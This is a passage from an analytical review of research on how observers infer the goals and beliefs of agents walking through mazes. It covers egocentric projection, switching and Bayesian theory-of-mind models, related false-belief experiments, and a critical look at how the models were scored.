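Projection gives better predictions while the agent goes left, but loses this advantage at the first step back. If the threshold were 5, the observer would reconsider after the fifth step and switch to the uncertain-belief model because it explains the path better. The probability that the agent wants blue would then jump from 0.119 to 0.982. An observer with a 0.9 prior moves towards the same conclusion gradually, but has to keep track of both possible beliefs from the start.

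Pöppel and Kopp set the first threshold at 20 for S₁ and 1.5 for S₂, with β at 1.5. In a corridor, each step against the expected direction adds about 3.05 under S₁, so the observer would reconsider after about seven such steps, compared with three under S₂. The six-step walk would not trigger a switch under S₁, and the observer would be undecided between the exits at the end of it.

S₁ also rises when the agent chooses between equally good steps, although neither choice should surprise the observer. On an open floor with an exit diagonally ahead, the two best steps have a probability of about 0.48 each, so taking either one adds 0.74 to S₁. After 27 such steps, S₁ would pass 20 even if the observer had been sure of the right exit all along. S₂ avoids this because it adds nothing for either of the best steps, but the observer must calculate the probability of every available step to find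 Pₘₐₓ.

### Anchoring on oneself and adjusting

Psychologists described a similar process before anyone modelled it in a maze. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed that people start from their own perspective and move away from it in small jumps, checking after each one whether the new estimate could plausibly be the other person's view. They stop at the first plausible estimate, so their answer tends to be too close to their own view.

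In one experiment, participants heard an answering-machine message in which a man called a comedian hilarious. Some had read that the man loved the comedian's show, and others that he hated it. They then judged whether a friend who did not know his opinion would hear the message as sarcastic. With unlimited time, participants who knew he hated the show said yes for 50 per cent of such messages, and those who knew he loved it said yes for 45 per cent, which was not a significant difference. With three seconds to answer, the figures were 66 per cent for those who knew he hated it and 28 per cent for those who knew he loved it.

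Hurried participants also took longer to answer when they decided that the friend would understand the message differently from themselves, averaging 1.01 seconds compared with 0.82. In another experiment, people who knew which cup held Coke and which Pepsi estimated what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The average estimate was 65 per cent, but it fell to 54 per cent when there was a prize for accuracy. The true figure was 50 per cent.

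The best evidence for the stopping rule comes from comparing people's estimates with what others in the same position considered plausible. Participants who knew that a message was sarcastic estimated that 61 per cent of uninformed readers would take it as sincere. A separate group with the same knowledge considered anything from 59 to 73 per cent plausible. The first group's estimate was near the end of that range closest to their own view, whereas blending their own view with what they knew about the readers should have put it near the middle. Time pressure moved the estimates but not the ranges, which suggests that hurried people stop earlier rather than changing their minds about what is plausible.

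The observer in the switching model similarly starts with their own knowledge and keeps the first account that is good enough. Time pressure would correspond to a higher surprise threshold, and a reward for accuracy would correspond to a lower one, but Pöppel and Kopp did not test either.

The switching observer differs from Epley and colleagues' participants in two ways, however. It changes models only after surprising behaviour, whereas the participants adjusted because they knew from the outset that the other person lacked information. Its change is also complete, so the observer's own view has no further influence. The partial projection that Farrar and Ostojić measured is closer to an adjustment that stopped early. So is the behaviour of the observer with the 0.9 prior, whose answer stays between the other two.

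Anchoring can also result from a sensible use of limited time. Lieder and colleagues (2012), in *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring*, studied an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference by moving step by step from one hypothesis to another. Stopping early biases its answers towards its starting point, but can be the best policy when time is valuable. In two later experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when delays were penalised more heavily, and adjusted more when errors were. The participants were estimating numbers, so the results support the general mechanism but not its use in inferring other people's mental states.

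Pöppel and Kopp's sampling observer assumes in every guess that the agent knows the map, so taking more samples would only give a better estimate of the answer implied by that wrong assumption. An observer who merely stops early could reach the right answer by thinking for longer.

### Self-projection in a formal account of mentalizing

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) gives a formal account of how people work out what others believe. It includes a procedure called self-projection, which starts from the observer's own perspective, and it cites Epley and colleagues for that choice. The procedure estimates what the agent thinks the observer believes, and despite its name, it does not attribute the observer's beliefs to the agent. In the maze, it would estimate whether the walker realises that the observer can see the colours of the exits.

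The observer infers the agent's beliefs by a different procedure, backward inference. The observer reconstructs what the agent has seen and heard, in what order and from whom, then proposes a set of beliefs that this history allows. The observer accepts the proposal if it explains the agent's behaviour well enough, and otherwise tries another, up to a limit. A walker who has never seen an exit has no source for its colour, so the observer cannot conclude that the walker knows it.

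Projection in the maze sense can therefore enter this account only if the observer is mistaken about what the other person has been exposed to. Gurney and Marsella allow for this, and an observer who misremembers that history will make systematic errors rather than random ones. On this view, observers who project have lost track of who saw what. In Pöppel and Kopp's formula, they may know that the walker has not seen the exits but leave that out of the calculation. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by first asking observers what the walker has seen, then what the walker wants.

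A third procedure, mutual reconciliation, combines the other two when people reason about each other. It also starts from the observer's own perspective, then revises both sides in turn until they fit together or the observer reaches the limit. This is the nearest counterpart to anchoring and adjustment, but it suits a conversation better than a walker who doesn't know anyone is watching.

Gurney and Marsella contrast their account with Bayesian theory of mind, which they describe as generally taking beliefs as inputs. That description does not quite fit the food-truck model, which derives the student's later beliefs from what he can see. However, the food-truck model leaves out hearsay and how far the student trusts it, both of which Gurney and Marsella include. They have shown by simulation that their definitions are consistent with one another, but have not yet tested the account on people.

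### Error or useful shortcut?

Projection does badly in the corridor example because the agent there is mistaken. If nine agents in ten know where the exits are and the tenth has them swapped, an observer who projects will name the right exit after one step about 80 per cent of the time. An observer who makes the full calculation with a prior of 0.9 will always name the same exit as the projecting observer at that point, but with a confidence of 0.805 rather than 0.881.

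Projecting the observer's own beliefs onto the agent does not make the first guess worse, even if the agent doesn't know which exit is which. The agent's first step is then random, so no observer could do better than chance. Projection makes guesses worse later, when the agent sees an exit and turns away, because an observer who allows for the agent's ignorance learns most at that point.

Projection reduces the computation the observer needs. In Pöppel and Kopp's tests, the true-belief model ran about 28 times as fast as the full model. It also makes definite predictions sooner. Pöppel and Kopp argue that a model that allows for every belief is seldom badly wrong but often makes only weak predictions, because almost any step would fit some combination of goal and belief.

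Epley and colleagues likewise regard one's own perspective as a reasonable starting point for inferring someone else's, because people's senses work in much the same way. They expect people to start elsewhere when their own view is plainly irrelevant, as when loggers consider what environmentalists think. By the same reasoning, projecting one's own beliefs makes much more sense in an office where everybody has worked for years than at a railway station full of tourists.

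The case against projection is strongest when observers cannot abandon it. Its errors are all in the same direction, so asking more observers does not remove them. An observer who rules out ignorance also has to attribute a walker's detour to something else, such as carelessness or a change of mind. Epley and colleagues suspect that this happens well beyond mazes. They suggest that someone who adjusts too little for what another person knows may attribute the remaining difference to that person's character. For example, a teacher who overestimates how clear a lesson was may conclude that the students are lazy.

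## Do people project their own knowledge onto someone searching a maze?

Pöppel and Kopp suspected that Bayesian models had matched people's ratings so closely partly because rating every possibility prompts observers to consider them all. In their 2019 experiment, they asked observers for a single answer instead.

### Four walks and 22 questions

Pöppel and Kopp picked two of their four-exit mazes and chose two recordings from each. In recordings 1 and 3, the agent knew which destination lay behind each exit. In recordings 2 and 4, it knew where the exits were but had to see an exit to learn which destination lay behind it. They replayed every walk at a constant pace, which removed any hesitation, so observers could judge only by the route.

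The observers could see what lay behind every exit. They knew from the instructions that each player had to reach one destination as quickly as possible, and that some players knew what was behind the exits while others had to search. They also saw a picture of what each kind of player could see, but had to work out which kind of player they were watching.

The recordings stopped at 22 points, six each in recordings 1, 2 and 4 and four in recording 3. At each stop, observers named the agent's destination or chose "I do not know". A second group first answered a yes-or-no question about whether the agent currently knew which exit was which.

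Pöppel and Kopp recruited 120 people online for the first group and 65 for the second, and paid them 20 cents each. They discarded a person's answers to a recording if that person named the same wrong destination throughout, or named an exit after the agent had turned away from it. This left 110 people in the first group and 57 in the second.

### What the observers answered

The first group tended to name the nearest exit, even when the agent's route led equally well to another. They also paid little attention to signs that the agent was searching. By the fourth query point in recording 4, the agent had turned away from two exits, but observers still named red as the agent headed for the red exit. Only 4.7 per cent of the first group's answers were "I do not know".

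That figure was 14.9 per cent in the second group. The two groups' answers about the destination differed significantly at 12 of the 22 query points. But Pöppel and Kopp recruited the groups separately and do not report assigning people to them at random, so the extra question may not account for all of the difference.

The second group's answers about the agent's knowledge changed in the right direction, but not by much. In recording 4, about 20 per cent said at the second query point that the agent did not know the exits. The share rose to about 45 per cent once the agent turned away from an exit. It never exceeded 55 per cent in any recording, and it fell again as soon as the agent headed for another exit. Even observers who had just said the agent did not know the exits often named a destination as if it did know them.

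Some of the "yes" answers may have been reasonable, because the only options were yes and no, and an agent that has looked at two of the four exits knows half of what the question asked about.

### Scores that favoured the models

Pöppel and Kopp compared these answers with those of the true-belief model, the uncertain-belief model and the sampling observer, which keeps one guess at a time. They tested each with a constant β and with a β that favours nearby exits. The table shows the overall correlations and, in brackets, the average number of matches between a model's answers and people's.

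| Model of the observer | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | 0.85 (4.06) | 0.91 (4.15) |
| Uncertain belief | 0.40 (3.61) | 0.45 (3.83) |
| Sampling | 0.94 (1.99) | 0.96 (2.32) |
| True belief, favouring near exits | 0.93 (4.22) | 0.96 (4.18) |
| Uncertain belief, favouring near exits | 0.40 (4.27) | 0.45 (4.34) |
| Sampling, favouring near exits | 0.98 (1.95) | 0.97 (2.32) |

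All of these scores are generous, as Pöppel and Kopp acknowledge. They chose the parameters that gave each model its highest correlation with these same answers, and held none back for testing. They also divided the "do not know" answers among the four destinations in the proportions predicted by the model they were testing, so those answers agreed with it perfectly.

The two groups are hard to compare because the second gave three times as many "do not know" answers. The true-belief model's correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91, although it should have fallen if the question about knowledge had made people project less. Some of that rise may come from how Pöppel and Kopp handled the extra "do not know" answers. The uncertain-belief model did not improve significantly. The gap between the true-belief and sampling models narrowed, which suggests that the question weakened the preference for near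 exits more than it weakened projection.

The uncertain-belief model was also at a disadvantage because it assumes that every agent is ignorant of the exits, and the agents in recordings 1 and 3 were not. An ignorant agent reveals nothing about its goal until it sees an exit, so the model gave every destination a probability of 0.25 at all ten query points for those recordings. Recordings 2 and 4 are better evidence for projection, because their agents were ignorant and the true-belief model still fitted people's answers better than the uncertain-belief model did.

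The match counts and the correlations rank the models differently. The sampling observer had the highest correlations but the fewest matches, while the uncertain-belief model that favours near exits had the most matches and the joint lowest correlation. Pöppel and Kopp counted every "do not know" as a match, which raised every model's count. It is also unclear what was counted, since one average for recording 3 is 4.22 and that recording had only four query points. The case for projection therefore depends on the correlations, which describe the group's average answers, not any individual observer's.

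### Could a careful observer have given the same answers?

Observers in this experiment could sensibly have started by assuming that the agent knew the exits, because they knew that some agents did.

Suppose half the agents know the exits, all four goals are equally likely, and an agent walks straight towards the red exit. An agent that knows the exits does this only if it wants red, while one that doesn't know them does it one time in four, whatever it wants. After seeing the walk, a careful observer still considers the two kinds of agent equally likely, and gives red a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. This observer would therefore name red as the goal, as would an observer who projects their own knowledge of the exits onto the agent.

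Once the agent has looked at an exit and turned away, the careful observer gives each of the other three destinations a probability of one third. After the agent turns away from a second exit, the two remaining destinations each have a probability of one half. If the agent then heads for the red exit without having seen what is behind it, red is still as likely as the other remaining destination.

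Careful observers would differ mainly in being less confident, and the experiment recorded confidence only through the "do not know" option. Pöppel and Kopp argue that an optimal observer would choose this option whenever several destinations were possible, which is most of the time. But people may prefer to guess, particularly when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The low rate of "do not know" responses is therefore weak evidence that participants thought the agent was informed.

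Some observers may also have taken the question to mean "where is the agent going now?" An observer who reads it this way can see that the agent is heading for a red door, and will answer "red" without considering what the agent knows. Pöppel and Kopp tried to prevent this by asking which destination the agent wanted to reach "after leaving the maze". They think a simple strategy is a more likely explanation than a misreading, but acknowledge that they can't be certain how people understood the question.

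A preference for the nearest exit would produce similar answers, and the models cannot distinguish it from projection. In the true-belief model, favouring a near exit means favouring the colour that the observer can see behind it. In the uncertain-belief model, the agent doesn't know which colour is behind the near exit, so favouring that exit favours no colour. This is why changing β left that model's correlation at 0.40. Separating the two explanations requires a group of observers who watch the same walk without seeing the colours behind the exits.

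### A book that only some observers could see

*Less Egocentric Biases in Theory of Mind When Observing Agents* (Pöppel, Kopp and Marsella, 2021) included such a group. The agent, a smiley face in its own home, urgently needed a blue book that a friend had left in one of three bookshelves. Observers knew what it was looking for, so they had no goal to infer. The instructions did not specify whether the agent knew which bookshelf held the book.

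One shelf was to the left of the agent's starting point and two were to the right. The agent checked the left shelf, found nothing, and came back to a junction between the other two. There the observers predicted whether its next step would be towards the nearer shelf or the farther one, which always held the book. They answered on a seven-point scale, from certain of one direction to certain of the other, with "I do not know" in the middle. They had also made predictions at the start and just after the agent set off to the left.

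In half the conditions, observers could see the book from the beginning, and in the other half they couldn't see it until the agent found it. The shelf with the book was only slightly farther from the junction than the other shelf in the short layout, and much farther in the long layout. Each of the 242 participants saw only one film, because in earlier trials people who had watched one agent search applied what they had learned to new agents and new homes.

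The hidden condition is the key control because observers who could not see the book knew no more about its location than the agent did, so they had no knowledge to project. Their predictions show how strongly people favour the nearer shelf for reasons other than projection. If observers who can see the book predict more steps towards it after watching the same walk, knowing where it is must have caused the difference.

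At the junction, seeing the book shifted predictions towards it in the short layout but made no significant difference in the long one. The same pattern appeared when Pöppel and colleagues counted only the direction people chose, ignoring how certain they were. The results differed at the two earlier points.

| When observers made the prediction | Effect of seeing the book, short layout | Effect of seeing the book, long layout |
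| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Significant (p < 0.02) | Significant (p < 0.0001) |
| After the agent set off to the left | Not significant | Significant (p < 0.02) |
| At the junction, after the left shelf | Significant (p < 0.0006) | Not significant |

The result in the short layout is the best evidence of projection in these experiments. Observers in both groups could favour the nearer shelf, so that preference cannot explain the difference between them. A misreading of "where now?" cannot explain it either, since the question was about the next step. A default assumption that agents are informed could explain the predictions at the start, where Pöppel and colleagues call an egocentric guess reasonable. It does not explain the predictions at the junction well, because an agent that knew where the book was would not have gone to the left shelf first.

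The experiment also provides context for how rare "do not know" answers were in 2019. At the junction, none of the 242 participants chose that option, although in half the conditions they did not know where the book was.

Pöppel and colleagues conclude from the long layout that observers are less likely to project when a wrong turn would add more distance to the agent's route. The effect of seeing the book did depend significantly on distance, which supports this conclusion. But observers may still have projected in the long layout. The difference there between the 67 people who saw the book and the 60 who did not was not significant, which is compatible with either no effect or a modest one, and Pöppel and colleagues did not test how strongly the data favoured no effect.

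A fixed amount of projection would also be easier to detect in the short layout. Suppose every observer at the junction gives a probability of 0.3 to the agent knowing where the book is. Suppose also that an agent that doesn't know goes to the nearer shelf with probability 0.6 in the short layout and 0.99 in the long one. The probabilities of a step towards the farther shelf are then:

| Layout | Observer can see the book | Observer cannot see the book |
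| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Long | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Seeing the book raises the farther shelf's probability by 0.15 in both layouts, but this takes it past 0.5 and changes the observer's choice only in the short layout. In the long layout, observers would choose the nearer shelf whether or not they could see the book, and projection would only make those who saw it slightly less certain.

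The earlier predictions also complicate the idea that a long detour makes people more careful. At the start and on the way to the left shelf, seeing the book affected observers' predictions more clearly in the long layout than in the short one, so their own knowledge did influence them in the long layout. They may have stopped relying on it once they had seen the agent search, or the long detour may have made the answer obvious anyway.

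Pöppel and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. Observers may share in the agent's costs and so think harder when the agent faces a long walk. Or they may think harder when the agent's choice matters, which it hardly does when the two shelves are almost equally far away. Pöppel and colleagues suggest a layout in which both remaining shelves are distant but about equally so. Observers should project little there if they share the agent's costs, but should project as they did in the short layout if they respond to how much the choice matters. A fixed amount of projection would also show up clearly in that layout, so the experiment could not distinguish it from the second explanation.

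### Saving effort without projecting

Both explanations depend on projection saving effort. Pöppel and colleagues compare a poker player in a tournament final, who has good reason to work out what an opponent is thinking, with someone on a walk who only needs to avoid other pedestrians. The idea is plausible, and people relied more on their own view when hurried in experiments by Epley and colleagues. But neither maze experiment varied the time available, the reward for a correct answer or the observer's mental workload. The extra question in 2019 changed people's answers, but it also gave them a cue about what to consider, so it doesn't isolate the role of effort.

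Observers can also save effort without projecting their own knowledge. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada describe a robot that must assemble a key from three parts, each available in several places, before it can open an orange or a green door. Suppose the robot's route would work for the orange key but is slightly longer than the best route for it. A full inverse planner treats the extra steps as evidence for green, but a person who hasn't noticed the shorter route is likely to say orange.

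To test this, Nakahashi and Yamada gave 47 adults in Japan nine puzzles of a similar kind. In each, an agent collected coloured shapes in a fixed order to make a product. Participants saw part of its route, chose the most likely of four products and rated all four on a seven-point scale. The predictions of full inverse planning correlated with the 36 average ratings at 0.765, and those of a model that favours predictable plans at 0.916. The researchers had designed the puzzles to make the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but it also means that 0.765 is not a typical score for inverse planning.

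Full inverse planning fit less well when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, with a correlation of −0.71 across the nine puzzles. Most people showed a strong preference for predictable plans, but some showed little or none, and a few matched full inverse planning better.

In this experiment, the observers and the agent had the same view of the grid, so the observers had no private knowledge to project. They seem to have overlooked some of the agent's options. Pöppel and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment alongside the 2019 one as similar evidence of egocentric bias.

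The same habit could affect judgements about mazes. Walking to the nearest exit is an easy plan to predict, whereas a search depends on what the agent finds at each exit. An observer who favours predictable plans might therefore name the nearest exit and underrate the chance that the agent is searching, even without assuming that the agent knows the exits. The experiment also weakens the suggestion that people reason fully when they rate every alternative, since these participants rated all four products and still departed from full inverse planning.

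### What observers say about their predictions

Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022), in *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, showed 60 people a short film of an agent looking for a book, made with the same maze software as the 2021 experiment. One group never saw where the book was, one saw it only at the beginning, and one saw it throughout. When the agent reached a junction, participants predicted which way it would turn and explained their answer, which could show whether they had used their own knowledge.

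Participants who had not seen the book chose the two directions about equally often, while both of the other groups chose the direction of the book more often. With only 20 people in each group, the difference in predictions was not significant (p = 0.101). Roth and colleagues recommend repeating the study with more people.

The explanations did differ significantly (p = 0.004). People who had not seen the book mostly referred to the agent, saying for example that it kept turning right. Those who had seen the book, even briefly, mostly gave reasons from their own point of view, such as "It was where the book was".

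This is direct evidence that some people used the book's location to predict the agent's behavior. However, part of the difference was unavoidable, because only people who knew the book's location could give it as a reason. Roth and colleagues also classed answers such as "it just felt right" as egocentric, though a hunch may not involve projecting knowledge.

The explanations also show that people can make the same prediction for different reasons. A person might predict a right turn because the book is there, because the agent has turned right before, or on a whim. The maze models are given only the prediction, so they treat these cases alike.

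### Are adults egocentric about false beliefs at all?

The maze experiments draw on an older claim that adults are biased towards what they themselves know when they think about someone else's false belief. Psychologists disagree about whether adults have this bias, even in much simpler tasks.

*Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a well-known demonstration from *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, whose design was much like that of Farrar and Ostojić's ball task. Adults who knew which container now held Vicki's violin thought she was less likely to look first where she had left it than did adults who knew only that it had moved.

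Later experiments suggest that this effect is smaller than it first appeared. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) reported seven experiments with large samples. They found effects in the same direction as the original but less than half the size, and calculated that the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. Boyce and colleagues (2023) included a student's failed attempt to repeat the study in a collection of such projects. However, Farrar and Ostojić reliably found the bias in three experiments with 1,308 people in total, when the person with the false belief belonged to the participants' own group.

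Researchers have also tested whether people's bias toward their own knowledge has anything to do with reasoning about other minds. In *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions*, Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018) used a task in which one person buries an object in a long trough and another secretly moves it. In some trials, participants marked where the first person believed the object was, remembered burying it or would look for it. In others, they marked where they themselves remembered the first person burying it. The correct answer was always the original spot.

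The 153 participants placed their marks slightly too close to the object's true location, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of the trough's length. This bias was just as large when they recalled the spot for themselves as when they thought about the other person. For the three kinds of question about another person combined, the data were 17 times more likely if thinking about someone else added no bias than if it added some. For the question about beliefs alone, the data were about equally likely either way. In an earlier experiment, the same team had found an equal bias when participants marked where an out-of-date film would show the object. That bias cannot have come from reasoning about a mind, because a film has no beliefs.

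Taking someone else's perspective may even reduce this kind of projection. In *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* (Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020), participants judged what colour an object would look through a blue filter. When they could not see the filtered object, their answers leaned towards its true colour. This bias disappeared when they were told to imagine how the object looked to another person.

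O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, looked for traces of the bias in people who gave the right answer. Participants watched films in which a man hides keys under one of two cups and then moves them to the other, either in front of a woman or while she is out of the room. They then moved a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two boxes at the top to indicate where the keys were or where the woman thought they were. A path that bends towards the wrong box suggests that the wrong answer attracted the participant.

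Taking longer to report a false belief is not enough to show egocentric bias. People also take longer to report a true belief than a plain fact, probably because they have to work out what the other person saw. They are also slower to say where the keys are when the woman is mistaken about it. Bias towards one's own knowledge should add a further delay only when people report her false belief, and O'Connor and colleagues looked for that delay.

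The researchers did not find this bias in either of their first two experiments, each with 76 participants. On their main measure, how far the computer mouse strayed, the data were 23.7 times more likely without the bias than with it in the first experiment, and 12.7 times more likely in the second. In the second experiment, the question about the false belief came immediately after the keys had moved, when participants' own knowledge should have been freshest. In a third experiment, the researchers told participants to keep track of the woman's belief. Their answers changed, which suggests that people in the first two experiments had not avoided the bias by concentrating on her belief.

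These results are compatible with the maze experiments, because O'Connor and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of egocentric error. People may fail to consider another person's beliefs, or they may consider them but still be biased towards their own. The mouse experiments tested only for the second error, since participants were asked directly about the woman's belief. The first group of observers in 2019 and all the observers in 2021 were not asked about beliefs, so they could easily have made the first error.

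The second group's answers in 2019 are harder to reconcile with the mouse experiments. Those observers did answer a question about the agent's knowledge at every stop, and no more than 55 per cent ever said it was ignorant. But they had to infer its ignorance from its turns, which is harder than remembering that a woman had left the room. O'Connor and colleagues accept that people might be egocentric when beliefs are hard to infer. They add that difficult tasks make it hard to distinguish biased reasoning about beliefs from a failure to reason about them.

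The result at the junction does not settle this either. Observers who saw the book may have concluded that the agent knew where the book was, or they may never have considered what the agent knew. The trough experiments suggest that seeing the book may also shift people's predictions toward it whether or not a mind is involved. Neither maze experiment with a visible book included a control for this, such as a machine that checks the shelves in a fixed order. If seeing the book also shifted people's predictions about the machine, the shift could not come from crediting the machine with their own knowledge.

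## How well do the models predict where people actually go?

The fullest evidence on how well the models predict the walkers themselves comes from paths that Pöppel and Kopp collected in 2018 and analysed at greater length in 2019. The experiments on projection measured what observers think. Baker and colleagues had designed the paths in their experiments, which gave a model of a rational planner an advantage. Pöppel and Kopp wanted to know whether such models could also predict real people, who overshoot junctions, get lost and sometimes succeed by luck.

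Of the 122 people recruited online, 110 finished all six mazes. Including the mazes that the other 12 completed before dropping out, there were 687 paths in total. Each person's mazes were randomly assigned to hide the exit colours, the layout or nothing, and the person saw one of two versions of each maze, also chosen at random.

### What ignorance does to a route

When people could see everything, over 83 per cent of their paths were within 20 per cent of the shortest possible length. This fell to about 32 per cent when the layout was hidden and under 8 per cent when the exits were hidden. The 20 per cent margin allows for small mistakes, since a wrong step in these mazes usually adds two steps to the path, one to make it and one to undo it.

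Hiding the exits lengthened paths in every maze. People took 45 to 154 per cent more steps than an informed walker needed, depending on the version. The effect of hiding the layout varied more. In three of the twelve versions, heading straight for the exit was close to the best route, and people who could not see the walls took only 14 to 22 per cent more steps than necessary. In another version, they took 163 per cent more.

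The conditions did change behaviour, but not always in ways visible in the path. If the direct route is open, someone who knows where the walls are and someone who assumes there are none will both take it, so an observer cannot tell them apart from their paths.

### Scores for five models

Each model predicted every step from the steps before it, with β fixed at 1.5. Every model treated all four exits as possible goals, although people in two of the conditions saw only one. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per path, where lower is better.

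| Model | All paths | Everything visible | Exits hidden | Layout hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| True belief | 47.8 | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 |
| Uncertain belief | 49.0 | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| True Goal | 45.6 | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Switching | 34.2 | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 |

The true-belief model, which assumes that the walker knows everything the observer knows, was much better than the full model at predicting people who did know everything, and much worse at predicting people who had to find their exit. The True Goal model, which assumes that the walker knows the exits but not the walls, predicted better than the full model when the layout was hidden. The switching model, which starts with the true-belief model and changes to another simple model if the walker's moves become too surprising, had the lowest average in every column.

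These totals depend partly on how far people walked. The path lengths that Pöppel and Kopp report average about 48 steps with everything visible, 85 with the exits hidden and 75 with the layout hidden. Dividing the totals by the number of steps shows how accurate the models were per step. The true-belief model typically gave an informed walker's next step a probability of 0.75, but a searcher's only 0.41. The full model's predictions were less definite but more consistent, with probabilities of 0.55 for informed walkers and 0.56 for searchers.

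The scores varied so widely between paths that the averages give an incomplete picture. For the true-belief model, the standard deviation over all paths was 59.8, larger than the mean. This model beat the full model on 61 per cent of paths but had a worse average because it was so far off when it was wrong. The uncertain-belief model showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. When the exits were hidden, it beat the full model on 58 per cent of paths, but the margins were wider when it lost.

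Some of the spread comes from the mazes, which differed in length and in how many equally good routes they had. The rest comes from the walkers, a few of whom took routes that none of the models could explain under any assumption about what the walker knew.

Pöppel and Kopp chose β by trying the models on samples from all three conditions, and based the switching threshold on part of the data from informed walkers. They therefore set both parameters using some of the paths they later scored. The risk of overfitting is small because they set only two parameters for many paths, and the results were stable over a range of thresholds. But they used the same β for all the models, which may suit some better than others.

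### A score that rewards vagueness

A model gets a worse negative log-likelihood when it divides its probability between equally good steps. Pöppel and Kopp therefore repeated the comparison with their second measure of surprise, which depends only on how much less probable a step is than the most probable one.

They conclude that the overall picture is the same under both measures, and the switching model does stay ahead of the rest. But the full model gains more under the second measure than that conclusion suggests. It did at least as well as the true-belief model on 39 per cent of paths under the first measure and 55 per cent under the second, which reverses their ranking. The switching model's lead over the full model also shrinks, from 85 per cent of paths to 73 per cent.

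The second measure isn't a good test of prediction, though. A model that always gives every direction the same probability would get a perfect total of zero, because whatever the walker does is as probable as anything else, yet it would have predicted nothing. Some of the full model's gain on this measure may therefore come from making vaguer predictions. The measure is reasonable as a trigger for reconsidering, but the negative log-likelihood is a better guide to which model predicts people best.

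### Choosing the model in hindsight

The switching model's scores overstate how well it predicts, because its score for a path is the score of whichever simple model it ends on. If it switches from the true-belief model to the uncertain-belief model at step 40, the score for the first 40 steps also comes from the uncertain-belief model and leaves out the bad predictions that caused the switch.

The comparisons between pairs of models confirm that on practically every path, the switching model's score is exactly that of one simple model applied from the first step to the last. Pöppel and Kopp counted how often each model did at least as well as each other one, so the amount by which a pair's two percentages exceed 100 in total is the share of ties. The switching model tied with the true-belief model on 46.4 per cent of paths, with the uncertain-belief model on 32.3 per cent and with the True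 Goal model on 22.0 per cent. These add up to 100.7 per cent because the true-belief and True Goal models tied with each other on 0.7 per cent of paths, which are counted twice.

In the corridor walk of three steps left and three steps back, an observer with a threshold of 5 changes models after the fifth step. Its predictions along the way would score 5.34, but scoring the whole walk with its final model gives 3.15.

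Hindsight can lower the score but never raise it, because the observer adopts a new model only if it explains the path so far at least as well as the old one. When the exits were hidden, the switching model's average was 0.1 better than the full model's, and the observer reconsidered 2.4 times per path. The switching model would almost certainly have come second there if it had been scored on the predictions it actually made. In the other two conditions it led by over 12 points, and the published averages do not show how much of that lead would remain under such scoring.

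Simple models can beat the full one even when the observer doesn't know in advance which of them will predict best. Suppose an observer gives the three simple models equal weight at the start, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards whichever is predicting best. The probability this observer gives to a whole path is the average of the three models' probabilities, so it is at least a third of the largest. The observer's score can therefore exceed that of the best simple model by at most ln 3, or about 1.1.

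The switching model's score is always that of one of the three, so it can't beat the best of them. An observer who averages them would therefore score at worst 34.2 + 1.1 = 35.3 over all the paths, well below the full model's 43.7. The published scores show an advantage to using a few simple models, but they can't show whether it helps to use one at a time and switch when surprised.

### Why the most general model loses

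The full model predicts less well than models that are special cases of it, which seems odd. Pöppel and Kopp attribute its weak predictions to its flexibility, since it allows for so many combinations of goal and belief.

That explanation is correct but incomplete, because flexibility alone should not worsen the score this much. The full model allows 24 beliefs about the exits and 2 about the walls, or 48 combinations, one of which is the truth about both. If it gave each combination the same starting weight and updated them all by Bayes' rule, its score on any path would be at most ln 48, or about 3.9, worse than the true-belief model's. For informed walkers, its average would then be at most 17.7, but the actual average was 29.1. When the layout was hidden, the same reasoning about the True Goal model gives a limit of 46.1, but the actual average was 53.1.

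The rest of the loss must come from the model handling goals and beliefs separately, so that it never uses a step as evidence about where the walker thinks the exits are. Until an exit comes into view, the model assigns equal probability to all 24 arrangements. Whichever colour the walker wants, they are then equally likely to think it is in any of the four corners, so every goal predicts the same steps. Even after someone has walked 30 steps straight towards the lower left corner, the model predicts the next step as if all four corners were equally likely destinations.

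In one path that Pöppel and Kopp analyse in detail, the walker could not see the layout, and the full model could not identify which exit the walker wanted until around step 68. By then the walker had seen the last exit on the route and was walking towards it. A person watching would notice where the walker was heading without knowing which colour they expected to find there, and so would an observer who tracked goals and beliefs together, as the food-truck model does.

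The study's scores are therefore evidence against simplifying a general theory-of-mind model by giving goals and beliefs separate probabilities. They are much weaker evidence against considering many possible beliefs at once.

### The price in computing time

Pöppel and Kopp also compared the models' speed, because they wanted a program that could follow people as they moved. On average, the full model took 33.2 milliseconds, the switching model 2.6 and the true-belief model 1.2. Running all three simple models at every step would take about 4.1 milliseconds, slower than switching but still eight times as fast as the full model.

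The exact ratios depend heavily on how the models are programmed. Pöppel and Kopp reported in 2018 that the full model took 553 times as long per step as the true-belief model, but in 2019 they reported a ratio of 28. A model that takes the layout as known can calculate each distance once and look it up afterwards. For the 2019 timings, they cleared these stored distances after every path to make the comparison fairer, which probably explains most of the drop.

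All the models were fast enough to use in mazes this small. The 2018 figures imply that the full model took about 42 milliseconds per step, while participants took about 590. The time saved by using a simpler model would matter more in mazes with more exits, because the number of arrangements grows quickly. With six exits, the full model would have to consider 8,640 combinations instead of 192.

### Good predictions and correct diagnoses

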